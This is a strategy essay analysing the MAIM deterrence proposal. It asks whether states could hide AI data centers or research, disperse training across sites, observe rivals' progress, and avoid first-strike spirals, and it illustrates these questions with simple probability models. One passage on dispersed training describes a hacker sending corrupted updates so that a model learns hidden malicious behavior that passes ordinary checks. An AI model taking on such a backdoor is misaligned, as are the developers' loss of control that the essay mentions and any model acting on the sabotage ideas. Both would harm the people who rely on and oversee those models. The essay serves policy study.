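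That reassuring number depends on the agreement, under which inspectors would trace chips with both governments' help and the rest of the world would hold back progress on algorithms that a covert project could copy. Under MAIM in its minimal form, neither would happen, so China could hide more chips and use whatever methods American companies published or failed to protect. The absolute figure is also less comforting, since 1.5 million H100-equivalents is more than Colossus 2 appears to have today. At 1.6 kilowatts each, that many H100s would draw 2,400 MW, about as much as sixteen buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus, each of which Epoch AI puts at 147 MW. Newer chips would need less power, but a state would almost certainly have to divide them among many sites, and it might not be able to train one model that way.

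For now, a state could probably hide a site with tens of thousands of chips, but not one that rivals the largest data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hiding to get easier because better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs.

### Seeing the building but not the work

Even a perfect map of data centers would leave out what matters most, which is who uses them and for what. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site, because AI companies rent computing power under secret contracts. Military use is even harder to detect. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tries to estimate China's computing power from what its AI services would need, and finds that military use leaves essentially no public trace.

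Parshall reports that an observer with access to a good meter can tell from a site's electricity use whether it is training models or running finished ones, because the power draw has a different rhythm. This would be less useful for detecting an intelligence recursion, since the automated researchers would themselves be finished models. A data center running them might look much like one serving customers. Their experiments would include training runs, but ordinary developers carry those out all the time.

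*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the fullest criticism of MAIM on this point. In it, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who studies government secrecy, argues that states will struggle to observe each other's progress for four reasons.

The easiest things to watch may be poor measures of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize chips, computing power and data centers, but a new algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company developed it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their best models. The model shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

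The example supports Arnold, although R1 was not a secret project. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published a technical report on the underlying model in December, so the Americans who were surprised had mostly failed to appreciate public evidence. If officials can misjudge a company that publishes its methods, they will probably do worse with one that hides them. But R1 roughly matched a leading American model and did not overtake the whole field, so the mistake did little harm. Missing a project that was about to give a rival government a large lead would be more worrying.

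AI could also advance too quickly for other countries to respond. Arnold expects progress in bursts, so a company might make a breakthrough and use it before a foreign agency clearly understood what had happened. He cites Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. No agency could collect evidence, persuade its government and organize sabotage in that time. Even with a few months, a government might be too uncertain to act, or might attack out of fear on a false alarm.

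Arnold also expects development to be decentralized. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites. A foreign agency might follow the leading company closely and miss a discovery at another one. He thinks China can monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because American companies have been careless about security, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can watch its citizens with few legal limits. The many models that Chinese companies release openly reveal little about what those companies are working on now.

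Finally, spying can provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. A spy who learns how far a project has advanced may also learn how to copy it, and the victim cannot know which the spy's government wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated a good deal of spying on each other's weapons, but when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, a summit between their leaders collapsed. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will flood intelligence agencies with noise and disinformation, making human spies more important. Agencies often need years to recruit and place such spies, so they would have to start long before a crisis.

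Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are right that rejecting MAIM does not make a government better informed. But this only answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. Arnold's main claim is that the threat cannot work properly if a state does not know when to carry it out. To answer that claim, Hendrycks and Khoja need to show how states could find out.

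### Threats and inspections

They prefer verification, which would eventually include inspections of data centers. This faces the circular problem that Abecassis described in the MIRI essay, since a state may need inspections before it can make the threat that would get the other side to accept them. Ordinary spying is one way around this. Another is for a government to threaten a data center that it can already see unless the owner admits inspectors. The government would not need to know what work was being done inside, because it would notice if the owner refused.

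The confrontation over Iraq in 2002 and 2003 shows that a threat can force a country to accept inspections, but also that the country making the threat may not believe the findings. Under threat of an American invasion, Iraq let United Nations weapons inspectors return after four years. They found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program, but the United States did not trust the result and invaded anyway. It found no stockpiles afterwards. Inspecting a data center could leave even more doubt, since its owner can change what the chips are doing within minutes. Abecassis warns that anyone who coerced a rival into being transparent would have to examine what it revealed with the utmost scrutiny. The owner might also refuse an inspection, especially if the site really was serving customers.

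### Would a rival notice an intelligence recursion?

Hendrycks addresses the problem of timing more directly in a post that Abecassis quotes, where he wrote that a recursion would "likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". He and Khoja give a reasonable range of months to years, but a process can last for a year without outsiders knowing when it began.

The limited public evidence from 2026 suggests that companies do not report enough for outsiders to know whether a large AI project can be hidden. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges employees of frontier companies to press their leaders for more disclosure, including about how far they have automated their own research. It describes this as a return to earlier practice. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022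 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. The recommendation suggests that companies do not already report regularly on their automated research.

Chinese analysts can learn something about American AI projects from public sources, such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. But that estimate measures the speed of progress, and the red line concerns whether people still direct the research. A company could go from a little human direction to none without any sudden change in speed. It could also keep its best model for internal use, so foreign analysts would be judging it by products several months old.

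A rival would therefore depend mostly on spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja have reason for optimism here, because most companies have weak security and many employees would know if AI systems had taken over the research. An agency would probably hear about a recursion within weeks if it had a good source inside the right company, but otherwise it might not hear in time. Such sources will be harder to use at developers that move toward the highest security levels. Research restrictions are difficult to check even when governments cooperate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking them, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organizations and chips.

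With the earlier model's original numbers, a state holds back only if it thinks sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping its project. To stop it, the rival must know where the project is, recognize the recursion in time and attack successfully. If the rival has a 98% chance of knowing the location and a 95% chance of succeeding if it attacks, then to deter the state it needs about a 97% chance of recognizing the recursion in time. If that chance is only 50%, the project has about a 47% chance of being stopped, and the state goes ahead.

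A hidden building would do the same damage to deterrence, but the evidence suggests that a state could hide only a much smaller project this way. Hiding the work inside a building is far easier, since the state can use its largest data centers and say little about them. Concealed work is therefore the greater threat to MAIM at present. To address it, Abecassis proposes red lines based on things that rivals can observe more easily, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Rivals would then need to know less about the work inside data centers, but they would be threatening many harmless ones, and states would have a stronger reason to hide the buildings.

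## Can training be spread over too many sites to stop?

A state that cannot bury or hide its largest data centers could still spread a project across so many sites that no attack would stop it. Wildeford and Delaney list this as one reason maiming attacks might fail, and add that a developer could move a training run elsewhere after losing the first site. Whether dispersal would work depends on how well distant sites can train one model together and how much of the project an attacker must destroy to stop it.

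### Why the chips are usually close together

Developers speed up training by running many copies of a model at once. Each copy has its own group of chips and its own share of the data. At each step, every group calculates slightly different changes to the weights. The groups then average these changes and apply the result to every copy. Without the averaging, the copies would drift apart, and each would learn from only part of the data.

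The chips training a model may exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A data center's internal network can keep up with that, but home internet connections can't. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters (weights), would take about 5,000 years to train this way over connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits a second.

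A frontier model is also too large for one chip, so developers split each copy among many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results within every step. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta keeps the most demanding traffic within one zone of a building and arranges the work so that the traffic between buildings is mostly averaging. The averaging can use a slower link because much of it can happen while the chips are still calculating.

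### Exchanging updates less often

Most later work on training across distant sites builds on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, a method from Google DeepMind. In the original version, introduced in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each site has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update the shared model, from which they all start the next round. With eight groups of chips, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

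Later methods also make each exchange smaller. A site can round its changes to fewer digits, or send only the largest ones and save the rest for a later round. It can also send one piece of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips rarely wait.

Letting the copies drift apart between exchanges can make the final model worse, and the effect grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute to match a single site. Google DeepMind's own results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports an average benchmark score of 64.1% for a newer version of the method, against 64.4% for ordinary training. But the largest models in the team's published comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so the effect at frontier scale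 is still uncertain.

### The bandwidth problem in numbers

Suppose that several sites are training a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each. One exchange sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds on a link of one terabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites stop work during each exchange, then exchanging every *H* steps lengthens the training by a fraction

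16 / (10 × *H*).

If the sites exchange after every step (*H* = 1), each step takes 26 seconds instead of 10, so training takes 160% longer. If they exchange every 100 steps, training takes only 1.6% longer.

The example leaves out things that would help the developer, such as compressing the updates or sending them while the chips keep working. It also leaves out the loss of model quality when sites exchange updates rarely, the time fast sites spend waiting for slow ones, and the extra traffic when many sites combine their results. For a well-funded developer, the loss of quality is probably the most important of these, because the developer can buy faster links but can only make up for lost quality with more training.

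### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that pool computers over the internet. The community projects are much more dispersed but much smaller.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was, when it was published, the largest training run over the internet on record. Up to 20 participants at a time trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Most participants used eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and they could join or leave at any time. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections.

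| Run | Scale | Where the chips were | Reported efficiency | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14 sites, over the internet | Chips at work 82% of the time | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters | Up to 20 participants, over the internet | Chips at work 94.5% of the time | Lidin and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind test (2026) | 12 billion parameters | Four regions of the United States | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization | Douillard |
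| Nvidia test (2025) | 340 billion parameters | Two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart | No figure | Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Over 100,000 chips | Several buildings | "High" utilization, no figure | Li and colleagues |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained conventionally three years earlier on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Its developers compressed each update by a factor of more than 146, compared with sending four bytes for each parameter's change. The trillion-parameter example uses two bytes, so the same method would shrink its updates by a factor of about 73, and a 14-gigabit-per-second link could carry each one in 16 seconds. That speed is not far above the 2 to 5 gigabits per second that Google DeepMind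 used between regions, which Douillard considers relatively achievable with existing connections.

The internet runs are still much smaller than frontier runs. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Even an open academic project has a larger run than Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on donated computing power that uses 23 billion parameters for each token and 18 trillion tokens, or about five times as many operations.

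Training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier training about fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held, but it doubts this will happen this decade. The obstacle is gathering enough chips, since known methods could probably handle the slow connections. That obstacle matters less for MAIM, because a state trying to build superintelligence would already have the chips and would only have to connect them.

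Large companies already do this, though over shorter distances. Li and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, then spread Llama 4 over several. They expect future models to need millions of chips, more than the power grid can support in one place, and they are preparing to link regions that may be over 200 kilometers apart. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, Google has three sites around Omaha about 24 kilometers from each other and a fourth about 80 kilometers away.

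Epoch AI has worked out a much more dispersed design, with 23 data centers across the eastern United States joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. Each data center would sit next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and together they would use 10 gigawatts. The sites would exchange updates after every step, as in ordinary training, and each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second. Training would take at most 5% longer, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

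Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI thinks companies will prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Separate sites need more permits and more complicated engineering. But Epoch AI expects companies to spread out once projects exceed about 10 gigawatts. If so, electricity shortages will make frontier projects harder to destroy, whether or not anyone intends to protect them from attack.

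### Easier to interrupt, harder to end

Spreading a run over more sites can make it easier to interrupt. When the sites exchange updates after every step, a single cut cable or power failure can hold up all of them. If each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 23 would be available at once only 79% of the time. The operators could drop a broken site and carry on, but each change would take some time. A saboteur could slow the project by repeatedly cutting cables, since nobody can guard all 4,800 kilometers of them.

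Google DeepMind designed the newer version of DiLoCo to avoid this problem. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest. When a missing group returns, it copies the current model from another group and rejoins. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, or one chip about every 26 seconds. Divided into eight independent groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work. In a conventional run, the figure was 58% if the system could drop broken chips and 27% if it could not.

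These simulated failures were random and mostly brief, whereas an attacker would choose the worst moment and the damage might last for months. But the same design would help a developer replace what it lost. Douillard, Rush and colleagues added groups of chips partway through a run and combined two generations of Google's chips in one run, without making the model noticeably worse. A developer that lost its main campus could therefore use several smaller sites with older chips instead of finding one large replacement.

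### How many sites would survive?

Suppose that an attacker strikes every site once and destroys each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A project with one site survives 20% of the time. If the same project is divided equally among ten sites, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Dispersal makes it much more likely that some computing power will survive, but the expected share that survives is 20% in both cases.

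Spreading training over more sites can hurt a developer that needs most of its chips. If each strike succeeds 80% of the time, a developer with one site has a 20% chance of keeping everything, while one with ten sites has only about a 3% chance of keeping at least half. The result reverses if each strike succeeds only 30% of the time. A single site then survives 70% of the time, while a developer with ten sites keeps at least half of its computing power about 95% of the time. Dispersal makes the outcome more predictable, which helps the developer only if the typical outcome leaves it with enough computing power.

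Spreading a large training run over many sites often would not protect it, because an attacker could delay the run without destroying every site. A developer left with a fifth of its chips would need fifteen months to finish a run that should have taken three. That twelve-month delay would satisfy a rival that was six months behind, even though the project would continue. If the developer started with five times as much computing power as the rival, the attack would leave the two with equal computing power.

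Dispersal greatly increases the number of strikes a rival needs to end a project completely. If each strike has an 80% chance of destroying its target, two strikes on a single site have a 96% chance of destroying it. To have at least a 90% chance of destroying all ten sites, the attacker needs three strikes on each, or thirty in all. For the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design, it needs four on each, or 92. Each additional strike on another nuclear power's territory also adds to the risk of war.

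In the earlier model, a rival attacks only if it has more than a 40% chance of stopping the project. One strike on each of ten sites would destroy all ten only 11% of the time, so the rival would not attack. Two strikes on each site would raise that chance to 66%. The rival would then attack if escalation would do no more harm than before, but a 66% chance is still too low to deter the racer.

### What the sites still share

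These calculations assume that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently. That is roughly true of attacks with missiles or by criminals with explosives, but much less true of hacking. All the sites in a training run normally use the same training software, and the same engineers can log in to many of them. An attacker that found one flaw, or recruited one of those engineers, might be able to disable every site at once. If there were a 30% chance of this happening, the chance that at least one of ten sites survived would fall from 89% to about 63%.

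A hacker who controlled one site could also send out corrupted updates, which the other sites would average into their own copies of the model. Covenant-72B's training run needed safeguards against this because anyone could take part. A checking program tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model's predictions, and the participants scaled down any update that was unusually large. Such checks catch crude sabotage, but they might miss hidden malicious behavior, since a model can get better at ordinary predictions while also learning to misbehave in rare cases. Delaney has suggested that China might plant such behavior in American models, and spreading training over more sites would give it more places to try.

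Even Covenant-72B depended on a few shared services. Its participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and relied on the checking program to choose which updates to include. A developer could cheaply keep spare copies of such services, but an attacker who disabled them would still interrupt every site.

The sites may also depend on the same power grid, and their replacement chips come from the same few factories. Delaney expects the most extreme attack he lists, a high-altitude nuclear explosion, to set AI development back by years. Spreading training across any number of American sites would not protect against that, but the attacker would have to be willing to start a nuclear war.

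Spreading training over many sites also conflicts with the SL5 draft's rule that the weights of the most powerful models stay within a single facility. If ten sites each hold a full copy of the model, a spy could steal it from any of them.

### Research without one big training run

An intelligence recursion may be much easier to disperse than a training run. Its automated researchers are finished models, which do not have to average their weights after every step. They can work at separate sites and send each other code, results and written conclusions, which use very little bandwidth. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article describes the red line as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Such a fleet could be split among any sites that each have enough chips to run one copy.

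Some training is moving in the same direction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which machines can make independently, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, learned from attempts by more than 800 machines spread over the internet, and that these machines used four times as much computing power as the ones that adjusted the weights.

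An attack would shrink a dispersed fleet but might not stop it. If an attack destroyed 80% of the chips running the 100,000 automated researchers in Hendrycks's example, the remaining 20,000 researchers would still equal, on paper, 10,000 times the company's original staff. The loss would be more serious in practice, because large experiments need many chips in one place. But a rival that feared a recursion could not be confident that destroying 80% of the chips was enough.

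### How much dispersal weakens the threat

At present, dispersal weakens the threat of sabotage only slightly. The largest training runs that companies have described use a few buildings or campuses, usually in the same region, so an attacker would need several successful strikes instead of one. Projects that train models over the internet would be very hard to stop, but they are about a thousand times too small to give any state a reason to try. Dispersal makes little difference to hackers as long as the sites share software and staff.

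Spreading a project over ten to two dozen large sites in different regions would probably be enough to prevent a rival from credibly threatening to end it by physical attack. The rival would need thirty to ninety strikes on a nuclear power, and part of the project could still be left running. Delaying a big training run would take far fewer strikes. Destroying 12 of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would take about 15 strikes on average and remove roughly half of the computing power. That might be enough for a rival that only needed time to catch up, so a rival could still threaten to delay the project even if it could no longer threaten to end it. The same number of strikes would be less effective against a recursion, because the remaining researchers could keep working.

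Spreading training over any number of sites would not stop hackers unless the developer also separated the software, the accounts and the people with access. Separating them would make the sites much less convenient to run as one project.

Dispersal could come sooner than bunkers, which would take six to ten years to build. The biggest developers already have large campuses in several regions, and Google DeepMind has trained a small model across four regions without laying new cable. If that method works as well for models a hundred times larger, a developer could make its project much harder to destroy mainly by changing software. A rival would have little warning, because the buildings would look the same from above.

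## Do vulnerable data centers invite a first strike?

If a developer could soon protect its project from attack, a rival that feared the project would have a reason to strike now. Strategists studied a similar problem in the 1950s, when each superpower's nuclear bombers threatened the other side but were easy to destroy on the ground. They came to call a standoff "crisis-stable" if neither side could gain by striking first, even when both thought war was near.

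### The fear of striking second

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

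A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the fear feeds on itself. Suppose that striking first costs a government *a*, but saves it a loss of *b* if the other side was going to attack. A government that puts the chance of an attack at *p* will strike when *pb* is greater than *a*. Neither government knows the other's *a*, and each thinks that any value from −5 to 195 is equally likely. A government with a negative *a* wants to attack whatever the other side does, and the chance of facing one is 5 in 200, or 2.5%. But a government with a low positive *a* will also attack if it is frightened enough, so the full chance of an attack must satisfy

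*p* = (5 + *pb*)/200,

which gives *p* = 5/(200 − *b*).

If *b* is zero, the chance of an attack stays at 2.5%. It rises to 5% if *b* is 100 and to 25% if *b* is 180. At 195, both governments are certain to attack, although each had only a 2.5% chance of wanting to.

The size of *b* depends largely on how well each side protects its weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that bombers and missiles were a poor deterrent unless enough of them would survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach the enemy and get through its defenses. If an enemy could destroy American bombers at their bases, it had a reason to strike first, and the United States had a reason to send the bombers before it lost them. Missile submarines later reduced *b* on both sides, because a first strike could no longer prevent retaliation.

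### Where a data center differs from a missile

A state that destroys a rival's exposed missile protects whatever the missile would have hit. Destroying a data center offers little such protection, because it would usually leave the owner's hackers and missiles unharmed. So *b* in the calculation above is close to zero, and fear of losing its own data centers gives a state little reason to attack a rival's.

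That would change if a state's best hackers were AI systems running in the same buildings as its research, but the state could reduce this danger fairly easily. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the state could keep copies of its hacking models at several small sites, much as it keeps missiles on several submarines.

The owner of an exposed data center might also strike the weapons that threaten it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND lists this as one way to protect AI projects and warns that it could set off a major war. The risk would be extreme if the United States did this, because the Chinese missiles that can reach most American data centers were built to carry nuclear warheads, and destroying them would look like an attempt to disarm China.

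Schelling's burglar is an imperfect analogy, though, because most maiming attacks would be preventive. The attacker would fear what the project might make possible in a year or two. This fear can be one-sided, and the attacker would have to act before the project got that far. The fearful state is usually the one falling behind, although Mueller points out that a state that already had advanced AI might also attack to keep its lead.

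Mueller cites Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 as an example of a war started out of strategic desperation. The case also shows that an exposed asset can tempt an attacker. The United States had kept its Pacific Fleet in Hawaii from 1940 partly to deter Japan, and the fleet became the target. Six of the eight battleships Japan hit at Pearl Harbor eventually returned to service, so the attack delayed the United States but started a war that Japan lost.

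Being vulnerable to attack may also lead a data center's owner to rush. A developer that expects sabotage next year has a reason to finish this year, and testing is one of the easiest steps to skip. The threat would then speed up the project it was supposed to discourage and make the developer more likely to lose control of the resulting AI.

### Hair triggers and false alarms

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised the problem of instability in March 2025, within days of the proposal's release. Because it is hard to tell when a rival's AI has become dangerous, they expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They said the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

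Arnold gives two examples of mistakes governments might make. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China built superintelligence. A government with alarming but uncertain evidence has to decide which mistake to risk.

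| | The rival is close to superintelligence | The rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The project may stop, but the rival may retaliate | A harmless project suffers, and the rival may retaliate |
| Wait | The rival may gain lasting dominance | Nothing happens |

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival really is close. An intelligence agency notices 90% of the time when the danger is real, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

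0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

About two in three alarms are false. In the earlier model, a rival attacked if *sD* was greater than *E*, where *s* is the chance that the attack works, *D* is the loss it prevents and *E* is the cost of escalation. Because the alarm may be false, a government must now multiply *sD* by 0.32, the chance that the alarm is real. With *s* at 0.95, *D* at 100 and *E* at 40, the result is about 30, so the government holds off. If *D* is 1,000, the result is about 305, and the government attacks even though it knows the alarm is probably false.

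This supports the hair-trigger objection, but the result depends on whether the government can afford to wait. Suppose it could learn the truth in a few months, before the rival finished its project. Attacking now costs it 40 in escalation, plus the chance that the danger is real and the attack fails, for an expected loss of

40 + 0.32 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 56.

If the government waits and the data center stays just as exposed, the government will attack only if the danger turns out to be real. Its expected loss is then 0.32 × (40 + 50), or about 29, so waiting is clearly better. If the owner uses those months to protect the project, so that an attack would work only half the time, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.32 × (40 + 500), or about 173, and the government would attack at once instead.

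With these numbers, waiting is better as long as a later attack would still have at least about an 87% chance of working. Lasting vulnerability can therefore make a rival more patient. The pressure to strike early comes from expecting the chance to attack to disappear, either because the owner is protecting the project or because AI is advancing too fast for anyone to wait. The patience that vulnerability can encourage is a point in MAIM's favor, though critics tend to count exposure only as a temptation to attack.

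According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary in Spanish, uncertainty about how large and how near a danger is might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

### The preemptive spiral

Arnold also fears that each side could attack because it expects the other to. A side that thinks it looks close to superintelligence would expect its rival to attack and win, so it would conclude that it must attack first. Each side also knows that the other is reasoning the same way, which adds to the pressure to attack.

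This is Schelling's reciprocal fear applied to AI, but attacking first helps only if it prevents the other side's attack. The spiral would therefore make sense only if each side needed its data centers to attack, or if the first strike were broad enough to cripple the other side's forces. Otherwise, the strike would give the victim a stronger motive to hit back, because the victim would now be further behind. Frightened leaders might overlook this, especially if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

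Mueller coauthored the hair-trigger warning, but he is less worried in his later chapter. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and observes that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. This is reassuring about missile strikes, which someone must order knowing they may start a war, but less so about hacking, because an official who approves a quiet intrusion may not think of it as going to war. Mueller considers limited attacks harder to deter, since they can look safe, cheap and easy to conceal, and a small conflict can grow into a large one.

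States might also sabotage each other without panicking or making a mistake. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which each does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in RAND's model, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the outcome less stable.

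Repeating a game often helps players cooperate, because they can punish a betrayal in the next round. Repetition would help less in an AI race if one round could give the winner a permanent lead. The model's results depend on the payoffs its author chose, but they show that expecting sabotage is not enough to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states that expect sabotage will give up the race, but in RAND's basic model they keep racing, as the players did in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described.

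### A threat that nobody believes

Wildeford and Delaney come close to the opposite objection, that the United States may not believe China would carry out an attack. They argue that a maiming attack could bring nuclear retaliation, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination. Governments also now see training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data center as "beyond the pale".

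Rehman and colleagues worry both that states will attack too readily and that they will never dare to attack. The two problems can occur together, even though they seem opposed. China might mean its threat while the United States takes it for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. An American government that remembered them might race ahead and be surprised by an attack that China thought it had clearly announced.

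The two objections also apply to different levels of escalation. China would be afraid to order a missile strike on Texas, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. A cyberattack is easier to order, so that threat is much easier to believe. Cold War strategists called a similar pattern the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither wants a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller conflicts.

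In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A China that expected to lose its independence might care more than a United States that stood to lose only its lead in AI, which would make China's threat easier to believe. But both sides run the risk of nuclear war during the confrontation, and if each considers superintelligence vital to its survival, neither may back down in time.

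### Delaney's odds, read as odds of an attack

Delaney's estimates multiply to about 25%, which gives a sense of how these arguments might balance out. This is the chance that every step happens, so the chance of an attack is higher. Delaney does not estimate the chance of a war.

He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to be disempowered, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. He expects Chinese awareness of AI to grow, but says influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

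He sees only a 60% chance that China would then do serious damage, meaning a delay of at least six months. The strategic case for an attack seems strong to him, but he suspects that a government would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start one. A war over Taiwan would make it easier.

He also gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. He believes the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too. But American leaders might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

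| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does no serious damage | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China does serious damage and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China does serious damage and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

On these figures, there is a 42% chance of serious sabotage, and the United States refuses to give way after two out of five such attacks. A refusal would not necessarily lead to war, because the United States could continue its research at better-protected sites. But the 42% excludes smaller attacks and any attacks by Russia or the United States.

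Delaney also points out that the steps influence each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response, and the United States may not race visibly if it expects to be attacked and to give way.

### How afraid would a rival have to be?

These calculations all depend on what a rival thinks it would lose if the project succeeded. Fearon thinks a nuclear power would lose much less than MAIM assumes. A strike to disarm such a state would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop the target from smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

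Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite being far richer and better armed, has gained no noticeable power to change how the regime behaves. If superintelligence only widened that kind of gap in wealth and weapons, China would have little reason to risk war over it.

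He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he does not rule out nuclear war. He sees a greater danger in reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or early in a war. If AI made one side's nuclear forces look easier to destroy, that side's leaders could be in the position Wohlstetter described. Hardening data centers would not reduce this danger, because it would come from exposed missiles and submarines.

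Fearon's argument about capabilities is persuasive, but governments act on what they believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, examines whether radical changes in the balance of power could tempt states to go to war, and which beliefs make a preventive attack more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes the paper's findings, the odds of such an attack are highest if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

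MAIM requires governments to hold nearly all of these beliefs. Only a government that fears domination can credibly threaten to bomb a data center, and such a government is also more likely to bomb one. Import AI describes a related dilemma for people who advise governments. Not telling officials about powerful AI seems foolish, but telling them could make a preventive attack more likely. Mueller recommends that a country leading the race avoid exaggerating the military potential of its AI when its rival feels insecure.

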